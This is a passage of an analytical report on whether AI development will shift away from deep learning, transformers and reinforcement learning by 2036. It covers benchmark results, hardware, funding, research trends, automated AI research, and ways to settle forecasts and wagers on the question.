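A trained model can now learn a new game with familiar controls from less experience than a person needs, so Gleave's complaint about data no longer holds there. It does still apply to the training that makes this possible.

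### Learning that lasts

Continual learning is harder than learning a new game because the system has to keep what it learns and add to it. Researchers usually measure forgetting by training a network on task A, recording its score, training it on task B, and testing it on A again. If its score on A falls from 90% to 60%, it has lost 30 percentage points to forgetting. A serious test for a working assistant would repeat this through hundreds of updates and also check whether learning A made B easier to learn, as it often does for people.

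The ARC tests don't measure whether a model can retain what it learns across many puzzles. A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so whatever it works out lasts only as long as the record of its play or the notes it keeps. Test-time training does change the weights, but a contest program can go back to the original network for each puzzle, so it never has to carry over what it learned from earlier ones.

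Developers' methods suggest that networks still lose old skills when they learn new ones. The K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4 teams both trained specialist models separately, then combined them into one. They may have had other reasons for this, such as letting several groups work in parallel, but there would be less need for it if a network could learn one skill after another without losing any.

Notes and long contexts partly make up for this weakness, as defenders of LLMs say, and the game results suggest that they do so better than a year ago. But none of these results shows a deployed network updating its weights for months, getting better at its work and keeping its older skills. Of the weaknesses on the list, this one gives critics the strongest case that a new learning method, and perhaps a new learning rule, is still missing.

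### Why the tests keep falling

People who expect incremental progress can point to how quickly models now solve critics' tests. Chollet offered the ARC-AGI puzzles as a measure of what deep learning lacked, and deep networks have solved each set. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 16 months before a model passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months.

A critic can answer that companies beat each test with enormous amounts of computation or with training aimed at it. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how such training could work even if the official puzzles stay secret. A model generates new puzzles of the same type, solves them, checks its solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, hardly any puzzle in the official set is new to it. The developers of the tests believe something like this happened with the first two versions,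 intentionally or not.

Their evidence is suggestive but weak. During a test, Google's Gemini 3 called the number 3 "green" and the number 6 "magenta", matching ARC's colour code, though the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its training data clearly included ARC puzzles, but the original puzzles have been public since 2019, so the same is probably true of any model trained on the web.

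The objection about computation has lost some of its force. Astra's best result cost less than its 62.7% run, and it came on games chosen to differ from the public ones. Entries to the ARC-AGI-3 contest face a much tighter limit. They must run offline on a single graphics chip within nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). ARC Prize reports that the first interim prize went to a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python. If entries like this come close to Astra's score on the hidden games, it will be hard to argue that such scores require vast computation.

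The objection about targeted training is stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the puzzles but 7.8% on the games, and even with OpenAI's settings it got only 38.3% on the easier public games. If the puzzles had measured a general ability to handle new problems, it should have done better on the games. But ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so a new version will start with low scores however general the models have become.

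To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need tests that nobody selected for being hard for AI and nobody could train for. An independent group could prepare, say, twenty kinds of unfamiliar task now, keep even their format secret, and give them to each new generation of models under the same cost limits. If scores on the secret tasks rise about as fast as scores on public tests, the models are getting better at novel problems in general. If only the public scores rise much, companies are mostly training for the tests. Witness is a small version of this experiment, and its results for Opus 5 suggest targeted training. But it is one person's benchmark, and its puzzles resemble ARC's games.

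*Schema* (2026) notes that ARC Prize doesn't release its hidden games for general academic use, so most academics can experiment only with the 25 public ones, which every developer has seen. AI companies could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of a model, leaving all grid puzzles and similar games out of one copy's training but otherwise training both the same way, and comparing them on ARC-AGI-3. If the copy trained without the puzzles and games did nearly as well, the critics' explanation would be wrong.

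Even if the critics are right about targeted training, another method may not take over. A company that can train a model for puzzles can also train one for tax returns or circuit design, as long as it can collect examples and check the results. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that automation will spread this way, starting where the data is available and the investment pays. Covering the economy like this would be expensive and not very intelligent, but it could keep deep learning in front for a long time. To displace it, a rival would have to do better on work where examples are scarce and nobody can check the answer quickly, and then be cheap enough on everything else that companies stopped paying for deep learning.

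## What holds the field in place and what could move it

A method that beats deep learning at some kind of work still needs chips that run it efficiently, investors who will pay for it and researchers who want to work on it. All three currently favour deep networks. AI systems that do research are a newer influence, and people disagree about whether these systems will bring a successor sooner or mostly improve existing networks.

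### Chips and the hardware lottery

Most of the computation in a deep network is matrix multiplication. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 units has 16 million weights, so it needs 16 billion multiplications to process 1,000 tokens. None of these depends on the result of another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic circuits can do thousands at once. The chip can also fetch a weight from memory once and use it for many tokens, which saves a lot of time because fetching a number is often slower than multiplying it.

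A search for programs has to run many candidates that each need different instructions. One sorts a list, another doubles every number in it, and a third loops until some condition holds. A chip designed to apply one instruction to thousands of numbers at a time would leave most of its calculating units idle on this work.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning, which lost this lottery for decades. Versions of backpropagation date from 1963, and by 1989 researchers were using it to train convolutional networks. But ordinary processors (CPUs) work through instructions in order and exchange data with memory over a single channel, so they were far too slow for networks with many layers. Most of the special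 AI machines of the 1980s and early 1990s did not help, because their designers had built them for the logic languages of symbolic AI.

In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics processors (GPUs), built for games and films, were very good at matrix multiplication. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to recognize cats in images. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

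Deep learning is now the dominant approach, and Hooker argues that specialized chips make it more expensive to try anything unusual. She cites capsule networks, which were designed to help image networks handle rotated objects and represent how parts fit together. Barham and Isard reported in 2019 that their unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips. Capsule networks are still deep networks, so unsuitable chips can hold back even a new architecture within deep learning. But Hooker concedes that it's hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, and capsule networks may have had other problems.

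Later predictions of this kind have a mixed record. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, but Google and NVIDIA have since built text-diffusion models. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) says that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that aren't yet common, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them. Hooker's account suggests that manufacturers respond mainly to ideas that make existing networks cheaper. When she wrote, a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and it paid off only if people used it for more than three years.

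If a new method needed its own chips and produced its first convincing result in 2030, the chips might arrive in 2033, leaving companies three years to fill data centres with them before 2036. Hardware made from new materials takes 10 to 20 years, according to Hooker, so a method that depended on it would probably miss the 2036 deadline unless the hardware is already well advanced.

Most of the proposed successors don't need new chips, however. LeCun's JEPAs are transformers. A network with a brain-inspired learning rule would still multiply inputs by weights, even if it updated the weights differently. Program search runs poorly on GPUs, but Case and Danger's evolutionary search used so little computation that it may not need them. The chips are therefore a serious obstacle only to methods that need a lot of computation and can't do it as large matrix multiplications.

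### Money for and against the current approach

LeCun, Silver, Chollet and Sutskever have all founded companies to pursue their ideas. LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, which is a lot for a research programme. By comparison, DARPA, the American defence research agency, committed $1.5 billion in 2018 to a whole initiative on microelectronics.

LeCun raised very little compared with what companies spend on the current approach. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that developers have cancelled $85 billion of data centre projects in three years, as local opposition has grown in the United States. The cancelled projects were worth more than 80 times what LeCun raised.

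Jensen and colleagues attribute companies' concentration on deep learning to competition. Companies build on the same published research and similar computers, so little protects one company's product from another's. They therefore compete by releasing products quickly, which leaves little room for research that might take ten years to produce results. Jensen and colleagues think that usually only governments support such research for long enough, as they did with neural networks before anyone could foresee their success. They call another paradigm shift "virtually inevitable" but won't say when it will come, so deep learning could still lead in 2036 even if they are right.

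The billion dollars LeCun raised suggests that private investors will now take some of these risks. But of the four founders, only Chollet is clearly working on something that could end the dependence on deep learning. So far, private money has supported changes in learning method more than a move away from deep learning.

The large companies can also afford to experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments. They also cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's computing power grows at that rate, 1% of it equals everything the company had a little under four years earlier:

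3.3^3.9 ≈ 100

A company could therefore give an unusual idea 1% of its computers and test it at what was recently full scale, with little risk to its main product. It is unclear whether companies do this, because they don't publish what their experiments are for.

Plentiful computing power may also have influenced which ideas people found. A study by Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that better algorithms for text prediction raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year in small ones. Over five years, that compounds to about 98-fold for the large models and 8-fold for the small ones. One explanation is that good algorithms inherently need scale. Another is that developers expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that would use them. If the second explanation is right, there may be good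 methods for small computers that hardly anyone has looked for.

AI companies could also lose their funding. Cunningham and colleagues note that these companies pay for most of their research with outside investment, not revenue, so their budgets depend on what investors expect. If investors lost confidence in LLMs, companies would have to cut their largest training runs, and methods that need less computation would look more attractive. But a crash would probably also hurt the start-ups working on alternatives, which have even less revenue, so it is more likely to slow AI research than to make a particular rival approach dominant.

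### Whether research has narrowed

Economists can explain why a field might concentrate on one technology even when its members would be better off exploring several. A researcher who improves the dominant method can expect quick results and many readers. If she spends years on an alternative that succeeds, most of the benefit goes to other people, so she has a reason to leave the alternatives to others. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI research has concentrated in this way on models that generate text one token at a time. Shared tools and benchmarks make these models easier to work on, which attracts more researchers and narrows the search for anything else.

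Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tried to measure the narrowing in *A narrowing of AI research?* They started with 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, the online archive that Hao used, and picked out those on AI. A program then sorted the words in the abstracts into topics, and they kept 557 after removing those that were too general or too hard to interpret.

They calculated diversity in three ways. The first measures how evenly papers are spread across topics, and the second measures how different the topics are from each other, regardless of their size. The third, the Rao–Stirling index, combines these. For every pair of topics it multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them, which is small if the two often appear in the same paper, and then adds up the results. Suppose a field has two topics with half of the papers each. If the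 topics are close, with a distance of 0.2, the index is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05

With a distance of 0.9, it would be 0.225.

The first and third measures rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. The second levelled off earlier in most versions. The main result is that AI research stopped becoming more diverse, though some alternative calculations show a decline in diversity.

These measures probably understate how much methods have converged, because many of the topics are subjects rather than methods. If researchers who had used several techniques on images all switched to deep networks and then applied them to medical scans, street scenes and paintings, the field would have more topics but fewer methods. This could explain part of the increase after 2012. In the same data, topics associated with symbolic techniques declined, and statistical methods outside deep learning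 also declined, though by less.

Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that those with authors at companies covered a narrower range of topics on all three measures. Companies were more likely to study RL, recurrent networks and the efficient use of GPUs, while universities did relatively more on medicine, law and swarm optimization (a search method that doesn't use gradients). A comparison of 188 individual organizations was less clear. Across the two measures that account for topic size, companies scored lower in all twelve versions of the calculation, but the difference was more than twice its standard error in only three. Some of the narrowest organizations were leading American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, so moving research out of companies wouldn't necessarily make it more diverse.

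Those data end before LLMs became popular, but *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers on each topic in 2019–2021 with the number in 2022–2024. The number of papers on LLMs grew by a factor of 2.39, and seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in computer vision. The five topics that shrank most were all in general machine learning, and they included classical inference, offline RL (learning from recordings of earlier actions) and the training of deep networks. A topic may therefore shrink because researchers have stopped studying a method, or only because they use it without writing papers about it.

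Khanbayov and Kurban show how quickly researchers can change subjects. At the five conferences they studied, papers on diffusion models rose from about 128 in 2022 to 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025. They find that major topics often stay marginal for years and then grow rapidly across several conferences within one to three years.

This makes fashion a weak barrier over ten years. If a new learning rule clearly beat gradient descent in 2030, thousands of researchers could be working on it by 2033. Narrowing does more harm earlier, when the rule still performs worse than gradient descent and needs a few people to develop it.

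### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems could supply those missing researchers. Suppose one proposed learning rule in 10,000 would beat gradient descent, and people test 500 proposals a year. On average, it would take them 20 years to find a good one. If AI agents could test 10,000 a year, it would take about one year. Nobody knows the real odds, but this is roughly why someone might expect automated research to bring a new method sooner. An agent also has no career to protect, so a company could assign it ideas that a doctoral student would sensibly avoid.

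AI systems already do a good deal of research work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The figure is Anthropic's own rating, and it doesn't show whether Claude was looking for new methods or improving old ones. In another Anthropic comparison, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Agents have also set records on some optimization problems, though they still often fail at complex debugging.

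Cunningham, who works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, wrote the paper with eight economists and other researchers. They ask when AI progress would begin to accelerate by itself, without more people or chips. More capable AI makes research more productive, better research produces more efficient algorithms, and these make the next AI more capable. The loop sustains itself if one step's worth of extra capability leads to at least one more:

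(efficiency gained from research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The first factor is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the three factors to multiply to at least 1, the middle one must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point must make research about 15% more productive. Algorithms then become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point (0.15 × 6.5).

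The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff say that Claude now makes them about four times as productive, and 9% per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. At that rate, a point gained from, say, buying more chips would lead to about 0.6 of another point, then 0.35, and so on, until the effect ran out at about 2.4 points in total.

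The staff's own estimate is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. In METR's survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would give only 2–4% per point over the same 16 points. But the threshold is also uncertain. The paper cites an estimate that algorithms improve 10-fold a year when all stages of training are counted. Replacing the 3-fold figure with this one, and leaving everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. The estimate is a fairly weak reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

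Even if AI greatly speeds up research, it might not bring a new method, because it helps some kinds of research more than others. An agent can change the program that runs a model, time it and know within minutes whether it is faster. To test a new architecture, it has to train a model, and the result on a small model may not hold for a large one. A learning rule meant to let a system learn on the job for months would take even longer to test. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up the search for better architectures less than work such as making models cheaper to run.

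They show how such progress could stall. Suppose that two necessary parts of training each use 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only one of them. If it cuts that part to 5 units, the total falls from 100 to 55. If it cuts that part to zero, the total is still 50. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stop until somebody improved the other part. Likewise, agents that proposed 10,000 learning rules a year might test only a few hundred properly, because there would be too few chips to test the rest.

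*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that AI agents that do research for people will favour well-known methods and highly cited papers because such work dominates their training data. If so, the agents would share the field's existing bias, for example towards transformers over little-known learning rules. If many researchers use similar models, they may also all receive similar suggestions.

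There is some evidence against this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a website for data analysis competitions. The wording of the code became more alike as AI assistants spread, but Burtch found no evidence that the contestants' approaches did. However, these were people who chose their own approach and got a score from the contest. An agent that decides what to study, with no quick score to correct it, could behave differently.

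Cunningham and colleagues also describe how fast but narrow progress could lead to a broader advance. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps updating its weights while people use it. That would fix two of the main weaknesses critics see in deep learning. The resulting system might still be a deep network trained by gradient descent, though, so even such a breakthrough needn't be a move away from deep learning.

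### Which force matters most by 2036

Money is probably the strongest of these forces over ten years. Researchers can change direction within about three years of a convincing result, and chip makers build what they expect customers to buy. Investors decide which ideas get tested at full scale, and companies will keep favouring methods that can use the chips they have already bought.

None of this does much to prevent a change of architecture. A new design can use the same chips, data and most of the same training methods, and a company that spends billions on computing gains a lot from a design that is even 20% cheaper. AI agents should make such changes more frequent, because they can at least screen designs on small models.

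Changing the learning method is harder, because a company would have to replace much of its training data and many of its practice environments. But its data centres would keep their value, and investors are already funding LeCun's attempt. Such a method mainly lacks a result that LLMs can't match on valuable work.

Whether the field leaves deep learning depends a lot on what would replace it. A learning rule that trained layered networks with a tenth of the computation would in effect make existing chips ten times as productive, so the owners of large data centres would have strong reason to adopt it. Program search without large networks would make many of those chips less useful. Their owners would have good reason to keep improving networks instead, and a small company or a university would be more likely to develop the alternative.

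Automated research is the force most likely to overtake money as the main influence on the field before 2036, but it may at first make deep learning harder to replace, because the improvements that agents can check quickly are mostly improvements to existing networks. A rival method that arrives in 2031 might be good enough to beat the LLMs of 2026 but still lose to those of 2031, because LLMs had become better and much cheaper to run.

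## How such forecasts have been settled, and how to test the current ones

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts LLMs as fulfilling this prediction. He had also said that the key paper already existed, and the key paper for LLMs, "Attention Is All You Need", had come out in June 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea the next big thing would be LLMs.

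But LLMs are deep networks trained by gradient descent. If "beyond deep learning" means what it seems to mean, the prediction hasn't come true yet, though it still has until 2027. Brooks says he was forecasting how fast research ideas and hype appear, not which ideas would win, and he did well by that standard. His prediction can count as a success for estimating how often AI gets a major advance, but not for estimating how often it changes its basic method.

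Brooks has kept the wording of his predictions unchanged for eight years, which most forecasters don't do. But nobody wrote down in 2018 what would count as "beyond". Brooks also grades his own predictions, so he decides how to interpret the ambiguous one.

### Brooks's prediction for 2036

In March 2025 Brooks made five more predictions in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, all running to 1 January 2036. In the fourth, on neural computation, he expects "small and impactful academic forays into neuralish systems" that go well beyond the "linear threshold systems" researchers had developed by 1960. He adds, "Clear winners will not yet emerge by 2036 but there will be multiple candidates."

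A linear threshold unit is an early artificial neuron that gives one of two outputs, depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Modern units give a smoother output, but Brooks regards them as the same extraordinarily primitive model of a nerve cell, which neuroscientists moved beyond decades ago.

Brooks argues that people will look for something better for economic reasons. Training a new LLM costs billions of dollars, and its weights take up over a terabyte of memory, too much for a phone or most robots. Companies therefore have a strong reason to replace the model neuron, the way neurons form networks, and the way networks learn. But Brooks, though a critic of LLMs, expects nothing to have clearly beaten them by 2036. He thinks ideas take much longer to get from a laboratory to large-scale use than everyone assumes, and that displacing current methods will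 take much longer than ten years.

Brooks's prediction would be wrong if a clear winner emerged before 2036, for example if the leading systems of 2035 learned by a rule copied from the cortex. It would also be wrong if there were no candidates, for example if academics had given up on new kinds of neuron because LLMs kept improving. He hasn't said whether a new method would count as a clear winner if it beat deep networks only at controlling small robots.

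The prediction has also broadened slightly. The 2025 version is about the units themselves, while the 2026 explanation includes how they connect and learn. If a purely recurrent network replaced the transformer in 2032, it would be a clear winner among ways of connecting units, but the units would still multiply, add and pass on the result. This would refute the broad version of the prediction but not the narrow one. Brooks plans to summarize some of the candidates in his next scorecard, and a list would make a winner much easier to recognize later.

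### The Frankle–Rush wager

Machine-learning researchers Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech, and Jonathan Frankle have a bet that will be settled much sooner. Frankle bets that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the "state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing", and Rush bets against it. People can trade on the same proposition with play money in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* market.

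The bet is at least four years old, since the notes to the CS224U podcast's interview with Rush (*Podcast episode*, 2022) list it. Rush wrote a popular guide to the transformer that combines explanation with working code. He says in the interview that the transformer's value for translation was immediately obvious, but that he couldn't have foreseen how important it would become in the rest of machine learning.

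Volunteer forecasters on Metaculus have answered almost the same question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024). In October 2024, five months after will_aldred and elifland posted it, the combined forecast of 13 people was 72%. During 2025 it was 90% from 16 people, and by that autumn 98% from 19. Traders on Manifold have been far less confident, putting the transformer at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

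Play money probably explains part of the gap. A trader who believed the 98% could buy at 64 in April and expect a profit of about 53% by January. If the money were real, people would buy until the price rose. With play money, many won't bother, and some old bets may belong to people who no longer visit the site. But the Metaculus forecast comes from only 19 people, and some of them may not have looked at their forecasts for months.

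Metaculus's forecasts for different dates have also been inconsistent. *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), a question by the user Matthew_Barnett, has an earlier deadline, December 2025. In October 2024 it stood at 85%, and the question for January 2027 stood at 72%. That order made sense, because an architecture that leads in 2027 will almost certainly have led in 2025 too, so the later date shouldn't have the higher probability. During 2025 the order reversed. Metaculus showed 90% for December 2025 and 92% for January 2027, and shortly before the first question closed the figures were 94% and 98%. The wordings differ slightly, and 66 people answered the first question, compared with 19 for the second. A difference of a few points between such forecasts means very little.

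The gap between 64% and 98% is too large to dismiss in that way. It can also come from doubt about the rules. Suppose a trader is 98% sure that the leading models will still use attention. She gives a 70% chance that they will be hybrids of attention and recurrent layers, and a 50% chance that a hybrid won't count as "transformer-like". Her probability that the transformer side wins is then:

0.98 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 64%

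She could agree with the forecasters on Metaculus about every fact of AI research and still be happy with Manifold's price.

A second Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, gives some support to this explanation. Its rule is much clearer, with close calls going to the transformer, and it stood at 97% in December 2025. But that was only weeks before its deadline, and it had stood at 68% a year earlier, so the clear rule can't be the whole reason for the high probability.

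### Whether a hybrid is a transformer

Kimi K3 is a good test case, with 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers in its published configuration. It is plainly a transformer under the rule of that second Manifold market, which would have resolved against the transformer only if the best model's design differed from a transformer at least as much as a transformer differs from a recurrent network.

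Under the rules of Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model qualifies if attention layers pass most of the information between tokens. Linear attention counts as attention, so all 93 of K3's layers count and the model qualifies. If only full attention counted, 26% of its layers would count and the model would fail.

Under this rule, whether a model counts as a transformer might depend on what its developers chose to call a layer, so they could affect the result without meaning to. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn et al., 2025), a survey of alternatives to full attention, notes that the designers of Mamba-2 brought its recurrent layers and attention into one mathematical framework. The survey classifies another design, RWKV-7, as a recurrent network but acknowledges that it could be called a hybrid.

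In a third market, Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components counts as a new architecture if the model is also significantly better than earlier LLMs. A diffusion language model counts, but a mixture of experts doesn't. K3 could therefore count as a transformer in the first two markets and as a new architecture in this one.

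The wager's terms don't mention hybrids. One Manifold trader reports asking Rush about mixtures of experts, and says Rush replied, in effect, that they count as transformers if the experts are transformers. Another trader brought up Jamba, a model that combines attention with Mamba layers. A trader who had bet on the transformer would accept added components if they wouldn't be breakthroughs on their own. That test doesn't help much with Jamba, because many people considered Mamba a breakthrough.

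A model that depends on full attention for exact recall is "transformer-like" in the ordinary sense of the term, even if three quarters of its layers do something else. Frankle should therefore win if the leading models are hybrids of this kind, but his claim would be much weaker if only one layer in fifty used full attention. The two men could still agree on a definition before January, while neither knows which one would help him.

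### Four questions for 2036

Testing a forecast for 2036 first requires a definition of the leading systems. One possible definition is the best general-purpose system released by each of the five developers that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or a successor to it, on 31 December 2035. A change would count if at least three of the five developers had made it, so that no single developer could trigger the result alone by experimenting or block it alone by keeping its old methods.

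| Question | Yes, if this is true of at least three of the five systems | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Has a new architecture replaced the transformer? | It is a deep network with no layer in which a token can look up individual earlier tokens across the whole text | A hybrid with full attention in one layer out of twenty: No |
| Has the learning method changed? | It is a deep network, and predicting text took less than half of its training computation | An LLM that spent 60% of its training computation on RL: Yes |
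| Has the field left deep learning? | Gradient descent set less than half of its learned weights, or most of the computation behind its answers happens outside many-layered networks | An LLM that writes a simulation and runs it for a week: No |
| Has the field left RL? | Its developer used no rewards in training it, or shows that leaving them out lowers its score by less than a tenth | A model trained to imitate an RL-trained teacher: No |

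The first rule is deliberately strict. If a model counted as new whenever fewer than half of its layers used full attention, Kimi K3 would already qualify, and the question would measure how far hybrids had spread, which is worth asking separately. The strict rule also matches the test that Chen and colleagues set for their own claim about hybrids, so people on both sides have reason to accept it.

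The hard case in the second row matters most. If companies keep adding RL, text prediction could fall below half of the computation without anyone abandoning LLMs. Greenblatt would call that a success for the LLM route, while Silver and Sutton could call it the era of experience. A follow-up question about whether training started with text prediction would separate these interpretations. For LeCun's approach and a pure version of Sutton's, the answer would be no.

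For deep learning, the rule counts weights rather than computation, which can mislead. RL may use most of its computation to produce attempts at a problem and only a small part for the gradient steps that follow. A rule based on computation could then show that deep learning had ended even though every weight still came from gradient descent. The second half of the rule covers systems like the one Chollet wants, which would solve problems mainly by searching for programs, with a network only guiding the search. Programs that a network wrote wouldn't count as work outside the network, because otherwise every LLM that ran a long calculation would qualify as such a system.

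The RL question needs its rule about teacher models because a company could otherwise train one model with RL, train a second to copy it, and claim that the second had never used RL. Ordinary web text should be exempt because by 2036 much of it will come from models trained with RL, and almost no new system could avoid training on it.

The last two questions together also settle both meanings of "moving away from deep learning and RL", leaving either one and leaving both.

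### Who should decide

The simplest way to settle the first question is to read what developers publish. Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* lists the attention mechanism and other design details of 111 models, and readers can report mistakes. With a collection like this, someone could settle a question about open models in an afternoon. But it covers training in much less detail than architecture, so it wouldn't help with the other three questions. It also concentrates on text, so it might miss a system that had learned mostly from video.

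The larger problem is that several companies with top-ranked models don't publish their designs. On 25 July 2025, Fichtl and colleagues checked a popular set of leaderboards on which people vote for the better of two answers. They found one hybrid, MiniMax-Text-01, in the top 20 of one leaderboard, and no model "known to be built on an alternative architecture" in the top ten. A model with an undisclosed alternative architecture could have been there. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* puts GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 among the models based on the classic transformer. That is a sensible guess, but the public can't check which layers they use.

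Under the three-of-five rule, secrecy could decide the outcome. If three of the five developers publish nothing and the rule treats silence as "no change", at most two systems can count as changed, so the answer would be No even if all five companies had abandoned the transformer. An outside auditor with access to the designs could solve this by answering the four questions and revealing nothing else. Companies might agree to that, since a Yes or No reveals far less than a diagram.

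The comparison by Fichtl and colleagues also shows why a question needs to specify model size. Among models with 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters, two alternatives, Samba and RWKV-7, beat full-attention models on several tests. Between 14 and 70 billion parameters, the only alternatives left to compare were two hybrids, and only one was a realistic competitor. Fichtl and colleagues forecast that alternatives won't compete at the frontier "for the foreseeable future", but without a date the forecast can't be proven wrong.

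Samples of papers are useful for measuring what researchers work on. The 2019 count of 16,625 abstracts relied on particular words, and repeating it now could miss papers on LLMs, which often don't mention deep learning. It would be better to draw 400 papers at random from the main conferences, have two people read each one, and record whether the method depends on gradient descent. If 10% didn't, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. This would be a good way to test Brooks's "academic forays", since a candidate that companies ignore would still appear in the sample, but it wouldn't reliably show what the leading systems use.

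A panel can deal with cases that no rule foresaw. The Forecasting Research Institute will settle its AGI question by a majority vote of its experts, who could also vote on the four questions. A panel could consider unpublished information its members know, and it could judge whether an unfamiliar hybrid still depends mainly on its neural network.

But panels also have to interpret the wording of a question. Asked in 2023 whether the next big thing beyond deep learning had arrived, a panel might well have agreed with Brooks because LLMs were obviously a big thing, even though they are deep learning. It would be safer to ask separately whether something big had arrived and whether it was deep learning. If a simple majority decides the result, a single vote can turn No into Yes when the panel is evenly split, so the organizers should publish the share of votes. They should also exclude anyone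 whose own forecast the result would settle.

Relying on one person to settle a forecast is easier but less reliable. In Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, the person who wrote the question will choose the best model by "sole judgement" and then decide whether it is transformer-like. The price was 63%. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* is judged on benchmarks, use in products, published research and adoption by the major laboratories, across four fields from language to time series. Its price implied only a 15% chance that transformers would lose their position. Both markets are tiny, so the prices don't mean much. The second also has no rule for settling the question if transformers lead on benchmarks but lose in products, and a larger market wouldn't fix that.

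The best way to settle the question in 2036 is probably to use published designs and auditors' answers where they exist, and to have a panel vote on the rest. The organizers should write down the hard cases now, while nobody knows which side they will favour.

### Questions that come due earlier

The people in this debate disagree about things that should be visible by 2028 or 2030, so we should learn something before 2036. Most of them haven't given probabilities, so their answers in the table are inferences from their arguments.

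| Deadline | Question | More likely to say Yes | More likely to say No |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | Does a released LLM get better at a job over six months by updating its weights, without losing more than 2 points on its old tests? | People who expect incremental progress | Sutton |
| End of 2028 | Do LLM scores on secret tests of unfamiliar kinds rise at least half as fast as on public tests? | People who expect incremental progress | Chollet and Marcus |
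| Start of 2030 | Has at least one of the five leading systems learned mainly from video or other sensor data? | LeCun | Greenblatt and Alexander |
| End of 2030 | Can a learning rule without gradient descent train a billion-weight language model as well, for at most twice the computation? | People who expect a gradual departure by 2036 | People who expect deep learning to last, and perhaps Byrnes |
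| End of 2030 | If the Epoch index rises at less than half its usual pace for a year, does it recover within the next year? | Alexander | People who think a new method would need a long search |

LeCun runs the greatest risk of being proved wrong, because his deadline for replacing LLMs is early 2030 at the latest. If no leading system learns mainly from video by 2030, he will have been wrong about the timing, though he could still be right about the method.

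If progress never slows, the last question won't apply, and Alexander's claim that laboratories would quickly find a replacement will remain untested. If progress does slow, the question will test two parts of his argument together: that a suitable idea is already available, and that any frontier laboratory "willing to bet on it" (Astral Codex Ten) could quickly supply the computing power. A slow recovery wouldn't show which part was wrong.

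Byrnes's forecast is difficult to test early, because he expects hardly anyone to notice the new paradigm until shortly before it takes over. Until then, the evidence would look almost the same if deep learning were going to last. A string of results in favour of LLMs up to 2030 should therefore count heavily against LeCun's forecast but be very weak evidence for or against Byrnes's.

### How much one result can show

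Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. One forecaster might give a 10% chance of a shift away from deep learning by 2036, and another 50%.

| Forecast | Score if no shift occurs | Score if a shift occurs |
|---|---|---|
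| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

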